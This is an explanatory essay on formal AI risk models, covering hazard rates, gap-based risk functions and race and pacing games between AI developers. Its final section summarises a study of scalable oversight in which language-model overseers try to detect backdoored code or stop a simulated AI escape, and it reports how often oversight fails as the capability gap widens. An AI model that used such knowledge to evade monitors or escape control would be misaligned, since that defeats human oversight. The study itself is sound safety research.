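# How AI risk models turn safety and capability into a probability of catastrophe

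## What a risk function is

Formal models of AI risk describe mathematically how AI development could end in disaster and how likely that is under different policies. Economists, philosophers and forecasters use them to compare, for example, an unrestrained race between companies with a slower, coordinated pace. Many of these models track two quantities. Capability (A) is how much AI systems can do. Safety (S) is the accumulated knowledge and tools that make AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. Both are what economists call stocks, amounts that build up and carry over from one month to the next.

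Reducing capability to one number, A, and safety to another, S, is a drastic simplification, but it gives modellers a problem small enough to solve. A includes both skill at writing code and skill at deceiving a supervisor. S combines methods for training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, methods for seeing what happens inside it, and tests that catch it misbehaving.

To turn the two stocks, A and S, into a probability of catastrophe, a modeller has to choose a rule, called the risk function. It can be as crude as a yes-or-no test. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a developer deploys AI safely if and only if the "safety range" (the capability level the developer can handle safely) is above the "capability frontier" (the level the developer has reached). The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development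 Deadlines*, instead uses a smooth rule in which each added unit of safety knowledge cuts the danger from every later model by the same proportion.

Modellers have some data for other parts of their models. For example, the compute used to train AI (chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them) has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and Gan's model uses that growth rate. They have no similar data for the risk function. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so modellers mostly assume a function. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) introduces the formula for extinction risk with the words "we assume", and at its baseline settings even unlimited spending leaves half the risk in place. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists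 Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) choose a convenient formula for how technology and policy determine the danger, and call the model illustrative. All of them are open about this, but a reader who remembers the conclusion and forgets the formula can easily mistake an assumption for a finding based on evidence.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In most of these models, catastrophe means that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan defines it this way and attributes the danger to misalignment. As models become more capable, the chance grows that their goals differ from the ones their developers meant to give them, and people find it harder to keep them contained. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead mean human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model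 two profit-seeking firms whose profits both end permanently if a catastrophe occurs. Probabilities from different papers can therefore refer to different events. Jones's baseline of 1 percent is for extinction over roughly a decade, so it does not directly contradict a much higher figure for loss of control.

These models all treat catastrophe as permanent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calls the loss of control "absorbing", a term from probability theory for a state that a system can enter but never leave. An absorbing catastrophe happens at most once, so nobody can learn from it and prevent another. Treating catastrophe as permanent makes the mathematics easy, but it leaves out many harms that worry people in practice, such as cyberattacks or economic disruption, from which a society might recover.

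### One-shot risk and hazard rates

Some models attach the whole risk to one moment, such as the day a company finishes the decisive system. This one-shot risk is a single probability of catastrophe, P. An early example is the race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, the team that finishes first avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level S, which ranges from 0 to 1, so P = 1 − S. Jones's extinction risk is also one-shot. Extinction can occur only at the end of a period of perhaps 5 or 10 years, and spending during that period makes it less likely. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed, which helps them reach artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers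 the risk of doom.

One-shot models are easy to solve, but in them the months before the decisive moment are safe. Waiting is harmful only for other reasons, such as a rival getting ahead or benefits arriving late. In the abstract of a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to static models of this trade-off in which standing still is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, standing still is risky too.

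To represent danger that runs on through time, modellers use a hazard rate, λ (lambda). It is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The step from λ to a probability takes a few lines. Let Q(t) be the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. Over a very short interval dt, a world that has survived so far suffers a catastrophe with probability λ(t) dt, so

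Q(t + dt) = Q(t) × (1 − λ(t) dt).

Rearranging gives dQ/dt = −λ(t) Q(t). Dividing both sides by Q shows that the natural logarithm of Q falls at the rate λ(t). Now add up these falls from time 0, when Q = 1 and ln Q = 0, to some later time T. The total is the cumulative hazard,

H = ∫ λ(t) dt, taken from 0 to T,

and ln Q(T) = −H. The probability of surviving to T is therefore e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe by T is

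P = 1 − e^(−H).

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, then H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The difference is trivial over a year, but over 100 months H = 1 and P is about 63 percent, whereas adding the monthly chances would give 100 percent.

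The formula can also be used to find H from P. If P = 75 percent, then e^(−H) = 0.25 and H = ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving that cumulative hazard lowers P only to 50 percent, and doubling it raises P to about 94 percent. When risk is small, halving H nearly halves P, but when risk is large, P falls by a smaller proportion, so it matters whether a paper reports H or P. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. In Gan's scenario, the hazard at the end of full-speed development is 1.20 a month. Held at that level, it would give about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within one month.

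Hazards add across sources as well as across months, so a low monthly limit can still allow a large total. If three companies each create a hazard of 1 percent a month for 18 months, then H = 3 × 18 × 0.01 = 0.54, and P is about 42 percent.

If the hazard never drops below some positive level c, however small, the cumulative hazard after time T is at least c × T. This grows without limit, so P approaches 1. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, P passes 50 percent after just under six years and 90 percent after about 19, and the chance of surviving a century is around 6 in a million. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general result that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative hazard is finite, which roughly means that the world must eventually keep getting safer.

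A falling hazard doesn't ensure a chance of permanent survival either, unless it falls fast enough. If λ = c/(1 + t), the hazard approaches zero, but H = c ln(1 + t) grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If λ = c/(1 + t)², H never exceeds c, so the world survives with probability at least e^(−c).

Modellers who want a finite answer over a shorter horizon usually assume that the danger ends at some point. Gan counts hazard only until AI surpasses top human experts, reasoning that an AI that capable, if still under control, could help align its successors. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the hazard comes from developing the technology and stops when the firms stop developing it, even though they keep using what they have built. If neither firm ever stops, disaster occurs with probability one. Both are assumptions about the world, and a reader could reasonably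 reject either.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly capability rises from one level to a much higher one, so it has a definite meaning only when both levels are stated. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines them in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The starting level is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, and the end level is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's worked example, going from the first to the second takes 1.5 years if nobody slows down.

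Takeoffs of the same length can differ in how progress is spread over time. Gan adopts the same milestones and the same 18 months, with capability on an index from 0 to 1. Because AI speeds up AI research and compute keeps growing, the index takes about 15 months to reach one half and covers the rest in the last 3. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the upper half of the index, so most of the danger comes in those final months. Another 18-month takeoff could spread both progress and danger evenly, and many risk functions would give the two takeoffs different risks. Labeling a takeoff only "fast" or "slow" therefore omits information needed to calculate its risk.

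### Levels, logarithms and elasticities

S and A are the levels of two stocks, and s = ln S and a = ln A are their natural logarithms. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so doubling a stock adds ln 2, about 0.69, to its logarithm, whatever the starting level. If a stock grows by a constant percentage each month, a graph of its level over time curves upwards, while a graph of its logarithm is a straight line.

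The choice between levels and logarithms affects what a risk function means. Suppose that, in some common unit, capability rises from 100 to 200 and safety rises from 50 to 100. The gap in levels doubles from 50 to 100, but the gap in logarithms, a − s, stays at ln 2 because it is the logarithm of the ratio A/S, which is still 2. Two modellers could therefore agree that risk depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, yet disagree about whether risk has risen.

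The "safety knowledge" in Gan's papers is already a logarithm. Adding ln 2 to it halves the hazard at a given capability and pace, so it corresponds to s, though Gan writes it as S. In the fitted scenario, a month of safety research at the usual effort adds 0.086 to s and lowers the hazard of every later model by 8.3 percent. A year of it lowers that hazard by about 64 percent.

This assumption is generous over long periods. Steady growth in s means exponential growth in S, and after five years at that rate S would be about 175 times its starting level. If "steady progress in safety" instead meant that S rose by a fixed amount each month, 0.086 of its starting level, S would be only about 6 times its starting level after five years. Since hazard in Gan's model is inversely proportional to S, it would then be nearly thirty times higher than under exponential growth, other things equal.

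Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity for a 1 percent change in another. It is the slope of the curve on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Gan's scenario has an elasticity of one half between research compute and research speed, so 1 percent more compute gives about half a percent more speed, and quadrupling compute doubles speed. Jones uses the elasticity of extinction risk with respect to spending, and suggests as a rough lower bound that 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its current value.

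An elasticity can vary along the curve or stay fixed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep theirs fixed, with a hazard proportional to A^α x^β, where A is technology in general and x is the share of possible consumption that a planner permits. Permitting less lowers the hazard. The exponents α and β are the elasticities. If α were 2, 1 percent more technology would raise the hazard by about 2 percent, whether the economy was primitive or very advanced. In Jones's formula, the elasticity shrinks towards zero as spending grows very large, because part of the risk remains however much is spent.

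### Why the choice matters in late 2026

How much slowing frontier AI would lower risk depends on the risk function. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They disagree partly about how fast safety research can go and partly about how much a given amount of it reduces the danger at a given capability level. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared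 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that a slower path allows more safety knowledge to build up before each capability level is reached, but also lengthens the exposure to danger at each level. Delay therefore helps only if the first effect is larger.

The risk functions that modellers use fall into six families. In the first three, risk depends on safety alone, on the gap between capability and safety, or on their ratio. In the fourth, the required level of safety rises with capability. In the fifth, risk jumps at certain thresholds. In the sixth, risk builds up with time or with progress.

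## Risk that depends only on safety effort or preparation time

In the simplest family of risk functions, the probability of catastrophe depends only on S or a proxy for S, such as how often a company skips precautions or how many years it spends on safety research. Capability may affect who builds the system and when, but it has no direct effect on how dangerous the system is.

### Racing to the precipice

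In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the technical report behind their 2016 article, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability A, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of precautions S between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is A − S, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions and equals P = 1 − S, where S is the winner's level.

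In the model, how much safety a team chooses depends on its preferences. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − E, where E is "enmity". At E = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at E = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same S, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts S by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth S × E to that team, because with probability S the AI is safe and the team gets 1 instead of 1 − E. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, at an expected cost of ε/n. No team wants to change its choice once the gain equals the cost, so SE/μ = 1/n, and

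S = μ/(nE), or 1 if that is smaller.

With two teams, E = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses S = 0.5 and P is 50 percent. With five teams, P is 80 percent. In the two-team race, P rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, or if both teams know both capabilities.

Capability affects the risk only through the competition between teams. If every team's capability rose by the same amount, the differences between their scores would stay the same, so the teams would take the same precautions and P would not change. Widening the range of capabilities lowers the risk, because when capabilities vary a lot, taking fewer precautions does little to improve a team's chance of winning. In the two-team race without information, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers P from 50 percent to zero.

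A also has a narrower meaning here than the capability stock defined earlier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes it as how quickly a firm could develop the system, given its talent and money. The model has no variable for how much the finished AI can do. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be very powerful.

Modellers still use this rule. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two states that either race to superintelligence (S = 0.85) or pause (S = 1). If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is therefore 15 percent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The capability gap between the states affects only their chances of winning.

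The 15 percent figure strongly affects whether a state chooses to pause. Suppose two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, with technological uncertainty at the lower of the paper's two settings. By the paper's formulas, a state whose rival is pausing will pause too if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If S for racing were 0.7, that threshold would fall to 0.6 times, even though the model makes less careful racers faster. In the model, the risk of racing doesn't depend on how powerful the superintelligence is.

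### Counting skipped precautions

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replace the single choice of S with many small ones. Firms race through a series of development steps. At each step a firm either follows safety precautions, at some cost, or skips them and moves v times as fast. It then suffers a setback with probability

P = p_max × (unsafe steps / all steps),

where p_max is the risk for a firm that skips precautions every time. If p_max is 60 percent and a firm skips them half the time, its risk is 30 percent. In the basic version the setback is personal: the firm loses its own winnings and nobody else suffers. That is a long way from the permanent loss of control in most of the models here, though an extension in which rivals share the damage gives the same results for short races.

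In this evolutionary model, firms imitate rivals that are doing well. In a short race for a large prize, two firms that always skip precautions finish v times sooner than two careful ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p_max. Both would do better by being careful if v(1 − p_max) < 1, or p_max > 1 − 1/v. But imitation favours careful firms only if p_max > 1 − 1/(3v), because a reckless firm racing a careful one takes the whole prize. With v = 1.5, firms end up skipping precautions, to their collective loss, when p_max is between 33 and 78 percent. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) keeps the assumption that risk comes from skipped precautions, but places the firms in networks where some have many more rivals than others, which makes unsafe development less common.

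Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a version of this race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The winner received a prize but could lose everything, with a probability given by the formula above, where p_max was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

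The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. If real developers behave similarly, their relative position strongly affects how much safety they give up, as capability does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The experiment can't test whether the risk rule is right, because the experimenters imposed it. The same is true of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same game.

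### Safety as research time

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes safety depend on time alone. If a developer deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI) after T years of safety research, the probability that it is aligned is

π(T) = 1 − e^(−rT),

where r is the rate of learning. (Tan calls this rate λ, the symbol used here for the hazard rate.) The formula looks like the earlier one for the probability of catastrophe, but here it gives the probability of a good outcome. The probability of catastrophe is what remains,

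P = e^(−rT).

With no research, catastrophe is certain. If r is 0.2 a year, P falls to 82 percent after one year, 37 percent after five and 14 percent after ten. Each year removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so the reduction in P shrinks from 18 percentage points in the first year to 3 in the tenth. In an extension, r rises with spending on safety research, also with diminishing returns.

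Tan uses this function to derive a "suicide region", in which rivals deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose that deployment costs I, that the first to deploy wins a prize V if the AGI is aligned, and that a misaligned AGI causes each rival a loss of D. The first to deploy expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so deploying is better than letting the rival deploy whenever πV > I, however large D is. But the first to deploy expects a net gain only if πV > I + (1 − π)D. With π = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 20, rivals deploy at an expected loss when V is between 1.25 and 6.25.

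Tan argues that more capable AI will be better at getting around safety measures built for narrower systems, but the formula for π has no term for this. Adding one would preserve the cancellation, because both rivals would still face the same catastrophe, but it might remove the case for ever deploying. If π fell in proportion as V rose, πV would stay the same while the expected loss from catastrophe grew, so a more valuable AGI would be less worthwhile to deploy.

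Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likewise assumes that the risk at launch declines as safety work continues. Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait, given that they may die of other causes first. With an average of 40 years left to live, they have about a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If launch risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year, waiting another year improves their life expectancy until the risk is down to roughly 20 percent. That cutoff doesn't depend on the initial risk or on what the system can do. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because the risk soon becomes acceptable if progress is fast and waiting achieves little if it is slow.

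### Should a model leave capability out?

Suppose a company does five years of safety research, with r = 0.2, and then deploys an AI that can book flights and do little else. Tan's formula gives a 37 percent probability of catastrophe. If the same research precedes an AI that outperforms every human expert at everything, the probability is still 37 percent. The other rules also assign both systems the same risk for a given S or a given share of skipped precautions. This makes all of these rules very hard to believe as general accounts of AI risk.

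A defender could reply that these models concern one particular system. All the racers are trying to build roughly the same thing, so its capability is constant and a modeller can define S relative to it. S = 0.9 then means whatever precautions give this system a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, which makes P = 1 − S true by definition.

This defence seems reasonable for some purposes. Armstrong and colleagues wanted to know how rivalry affects the precautions that teams take, and a guess about how danger rises with capability would have added little. Because there is so little data on risk functions, making one fewer assumption about them is also an advantage.

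But if S is relative to the system, it no longer measures a stock of knowledge and tools, because the same tools might give S = 0.99 for a weak system and S = 0.5 for a strong one. One would mainly want a risk function to show how S falls as capability rises, and this definition leaves that relationship out of the model.

In the precipice race, the system's capability can still affect risk through μ, the spread of the teams' skills. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets μ as the difficulty of building the system relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Take two teams with E = 1 and no information about capabilities, so that P = 1 − μ/2. At μ = 1.6, P is 20 percent. If a stronger system is no harder to build but twice as hard to make safe, μ halves to 0.8 and P rises to 60 percent.

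The definition also fails when a modeller compares policies that lead to different systems, such as a treaty that stops development early and a race that doesn't, because S = 0.9 would then stand for a different amount of safety work under each policy. Carlsmith's toy model avoids this problem because its "safety range" is a level of capability, and so does Fudenberg and Koh's game, where the hazard depends on how far capability exceeds safety. Leaving capability out is defensible when studying incentives within a single race, but it is a poor basis for deciding how far AI development should go.

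### Why faster arrival raises the risk

When safety is research time, faster AI progress raises the risk by construction. Suppose that capability grows by g a year from A₀ until it reaches A*, the level at which developers deploy. The time available for safety research is T = (A* − A₀)/g, so Tan's formula becomes

P = e^(−r(A* − A₀)/g).

For any positive r, a larger g means a larger P. Doubling g halves T, which replaces P with its square root, so a 10 percent risk becomes 32 percent and a 25 percent risk becomes 50 percent. These results are not evidence that fast progress is dangerous, because the model assumes it.

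The same formula assumes that capability itself adds no danger, so raising A* while holding g fixed lowers P. A more capable system takes longer to build, which leaves more time for research. If the target is twice as far away, a 50 percent risk falls to 25 percent.

In the race of Fernández Domingos and Han, moving faster also raises the risk. With p_max at 60 percent, a player who makes six unsafe choices in nine rounds advances 12 steps and runs a 40 percent risk. The player could advance as far with no risk by choosing safely for twelve rounds.

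Two arguments in *Against racing to AGI* support this assumption. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and fierce competition moves people and AI systems from safety work to capabilities work. In Tan's extended model, the first effect shortens T and the second lowers r. But r might rise with g, for instance if more capable AI speeds up safety research. If r doubled whenever g did, P would not change, and if r more than doubled, faster progress would be safer. Tan's basic model rules this out by holding r fixed.

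Bostrom concludes that for many settings the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. If risk depended only on the launch date, developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a year would carry the same risk as taking a year longer to develop it. The pause is safer only if a month of research achieves more once the system exists than before, in which case capability also affects the risk.

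## Risk that depends on the gap between capability and safety

The most direct way to bring capability into the risk function is to subtract safety from it. Define the gap as

D = A − S.

In the gap form, risk depends on A and S only through their difference, D = A − S. Subtracting them makes sense only if they have the same unit, so modellers can measure safety in units of capability. S is then the highest level of capability that existing methods can keep under control, like the "safety range" in Carlsmith's toy model. Developers have a safety margin when D is negative, but when D is positive they are running systems that they do not fully know how to control.

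Adding the same amount to both capability and safety leaves the risk unchanged, because (A + c) − (S + c) = A − S. One more unit of safety therefore offsets exactly one more unit of capability, whether the world has a little of each or a lot. The gap form requires this assumption, which is the part of it most open to doubt.

### Three shapes

A modeller still has to choose how risk rises with D, and that choice determines how much a further unit of lead costs.

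If the hazard is linear in the gap D, say λ = 0.02D per year, each extra unit of D adds 0.02 per year to the hazard. A single overall probability of catastrophe that rose linearly with D would need a cap at 1.

If the hazard is concave, each unit of D adds less risk than the one before. With λ = 0.04√D, the first unit adds 4 percentage points a year and the fifth adds about 0.9. The first steps outside the safe zone therefore add the most risk, and a developer already far outside it adds little by going further.

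An S-shaped function is a natural choice for a one-shot probability because it stays between 0 and 1. With P = 1/(1 + e^(−(D − 5))), where D is capability's lead over safety, the first unit of lead adds about 1 percentage point, the fifth adds 23, and the tenth adds about 1 again. The probability of catastrophe is low when the lead is small, rises steeply in the middle range, and is close to 1 beyond it, where a larger lead adds little risk.

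If a regulator can cut one unit from a single developer's lead, the choice of developer doesn't matter under the linear hazard. Under the concave hazard, the best choice is the developer closest to the safe zone, and under the S-shaped function it is one near the middle of the curve.

### A race against a moving safety line

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh use the gap form in a game between two firms. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability rises at that speed. A is the leading firm's capability. S is calendar-driven safety, which grows with time however fast capability grows. Here it rises at a constant speed g, strictly between 0 and 1. The gap widens at a speed of 1 − g if the leading firm races and shrinks at a speed of g if both firms pause.

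The hazard is

λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0, and
λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0.

Here λ₀ is the amount by which the hazard jumps when capability passes the safety line, and it can be zero. The function φ starts at zero, never falls as D grows, and is concave, so it can be a straight line but not an S-shaped curve.

Suppose the firms start on the safety line and race for ten years, with g = 0.5, λ₀ = 0.01, φ(D) = 0.02D and time in years. After t years the gap is 0.5t, so it reaches 5 by the end of the race. The hazard at time t is 0.01 + 0.01t. Adding this up over ten years gives H = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so P is about 45 percent.

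If both firms now pause, the danger continues because AI beyond the safety line still exists. The hazard starts at 0.11 a year and declines as safety catches up, which takes another ten years. D falls at the same speed as it rose, through the same values, so the pause period adds another 0.6 of cumulative hazard. Over the twenty years, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent. The pause is still worthwhile, since racing for all twenty years would give an H of 2.2 and a P of 89 percent.

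The firms end the pause with A and S both 10 units above where they started. If they had moved at speed g from the beginning, they would have reached the same point in the same twenty years with no risk, but with less capable AI in the meantime.

In general, the gap widens at a rate of 1 − g during the race and closes at a rate of g during the pause, so the pause adds (1 − g)/g times the hazard accumulated during the race. If g = 0.25, ten years of racing opens a gap of 7.5, which takes thirty years to close. The race adds 0.85 to H and the pause adds 2.55, so P is about 97 percent. If g = 0.8, ten years of racing opens a gap of only 2, which closes in two and a half years, and P for the race and pause together is about 31 percent.

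These figures depend on the source of the danger. If the hazard ended as soon as both firms stopped, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a pause after ten years would keep P at 45 percent. Gan takes an intermediate position, in which a pause immediately removes the hazard of training stronger models, but the hazard of using existing models declines by a steady percentage and never reaches zero.

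### When firms would choose to pace

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm's profit is e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ is its own capability, A₂ is its rival's, and α > β > 0. (This α and β are not the exponents in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard.) Profits therefore grow if both firms advance together. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at rate ρ. They ignore any harm a catastrophe does to the rest of society.

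The racing strategy is to always go at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position. A firm that is behind races to catch up. Two tied firms race while they are below the safety line, move at speed g once they reach it, and pause if they are moderately above it. A firm that is ahead plays its best response to a rival that is racing to catch up. It may stop at once, or extend its lead for a while and then stop until safety or the rival catches up.

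Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on the two capabilities and the safety level, and neither firm could gain by switching strategy in any situation. The conditions are easiest to see with a constant hazard λ above the line. Suppose that both firms are on the line. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no risk, so each unit of current profit is worth 1/(ρ − g(α − β)). If they race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard acts as extra discounting, so the value is 1/(ρ − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much when

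λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm whose rival will race regardless faces a different comparison. It can't affect the rival's capability, so slowing from full speed to g lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α. It therefore keeps racing as long as

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

When the hazard varies with D, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ in both conditions with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth as much to a firm as it is under the varying hazard. It is an average of the hazards along the racing path, weighted towards the early years because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

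The two conditions create three regions. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms do not pace on the line forever in any equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

To apply this to the worked example, take α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, which are the figures in several of the paper's illustrations converted to a yearly scale. With g = 0.5 the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year. The outcome then depends on how steeply the hazard rises with the gap:

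| Hazard above the safety line | Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 + 0.02D | 4.6% a year | Racing only |
| 0.01 + 0.04D | 7.2% a year | Racing or pacing |
| 0.01 + 0.08D | 11.3% a year | Pacing only |

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it paced while its rival caught up and the rival then kept racing. It would earn 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races. If firms can also react to each other's past behaviour, the threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing in this region. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and races forever once either has raced.

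Making the gap less dangerous can therefore increase the overall risk. Suppose that better safeguards cut the slope of the hazard from 0.08 to 0.02. Firms that would have paced on the safety line, with no risk, now race. They run a 45 percent risk of catastrophe in the first ten years, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Raising g instead favours pacing. In this model, the effect of safety work depends heavily on whether it moves the line forward or makes it less dangerous to be beyond the line. This result calls for caution, since it requires firms to know the hazard exactly and care only about profit.

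The pacing strategy doesn't always lead to pacing either. With a slope of 0.08, two tied firms pause if the gap is below about 7 and race for ever if it is larger. They race when the gap is large because closing it would take many years at a high hazard, and they would probably not survive to benefit from the safe period afterwards.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a lag of L years. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds for any lag, and below the lower cutoff, it holds for none. Between the two, it holds only up to a maximum lag. With the profit figures above, that maximum is about 2.7 years at a constant hazard of 7.5 percent a year and about six years at 9 percent. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a reason for firms to let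 outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal research.

### Why fast safety progress may not end the race

Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard is linear and has no jump, so that λ = κD, racing still makes sense even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

A racing firm moves away from the safety line at 1 − g, so its hazard after t years is κ(1 − g)t. As g approaches 1, this hazard shrinks towards zero. But the extra growth from racing, (1 − g)α, shrinks at the same rate. In the limit, the effective hazard is κ(1 − g)/(ρ − α + β), and racing remains an equilibrium if this is at most (1 − g)α. The factor 1 − g cancels, leaving

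κ ≤ α(ρ − α + β).

With the profit figures above, the right-hand side is 0.04. If κ is 0.03, racing is still an equilibrium when g is 0.99 or 0.999.

Faster safety progress still makes the race much safer, even when it doesn't change anyone's strategy. Ten years of racing with κ = 0.03 carries a risk of about 53 percent at g = 0.5 but only 1.5 percent at g = 0.99. At the higher g, the race can last much longer before it reaches the same risk.

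The result also depends on there being no jump. If λ₀ is 0.01, as in the worked example, the effective hazard is at least 1 percent a year however slowly the gap widens. The upper cutoff, 0.2(1 − g), falls below that when g exceeds 0.95, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. A small jump can therefore determine whether a slow race happens, even though it would hardly affect the risk of a fast one.

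### Ratings and oversight

The Elo system for rating chess players uses a familiar function of a difference. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected score of the first is

1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives about 76 percent and a lead of 400 gives about 91 percent. The curve is S-shaped, and it has the same invariance as the gap form. A player rated 1400 should do as well against one rated 1200 as a player rated 2800 does against one rated 2600.

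In chess, people can check this against results. *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024* (2024) compares rated games with the expected scores used by FIDE, the international chess federation. A related proposal on FIDE's website shows favourites scoring well short of expectation since January 2022. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 whose results also departed from FIDE's table of expected scores. FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024 so that gaps would match the table again. Equal gaps kept their meaning only because officials had a great many results and could correct the scale, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

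Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply the Elo formula to a question closer to AI risk, whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge tries to find the right answer while two debaters argue opposite sides. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for sabotage in a program, and in Wargames it tries to prevent a simulated AI from escaping. They rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

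Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's. The overseer may work in stages, checking a slightly stronger model that then helps to check the next. With the best number of stages, the success rate is 9.4 percent in Wargames, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code, 13.5 percent in Mafia and 51.7 percent in Debate, where guessing would give 50 percent. They report in a blog post about the work, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, though in the paper Debate levels off near 50 percent.

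These numbers are extrapolations. The models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The models also played assigned roles in simplified games and date from early 2025 or before. The estimates give a rough idea of how a gap might affect oversight, but they are weak evidence about the probability of losing control of a current system.

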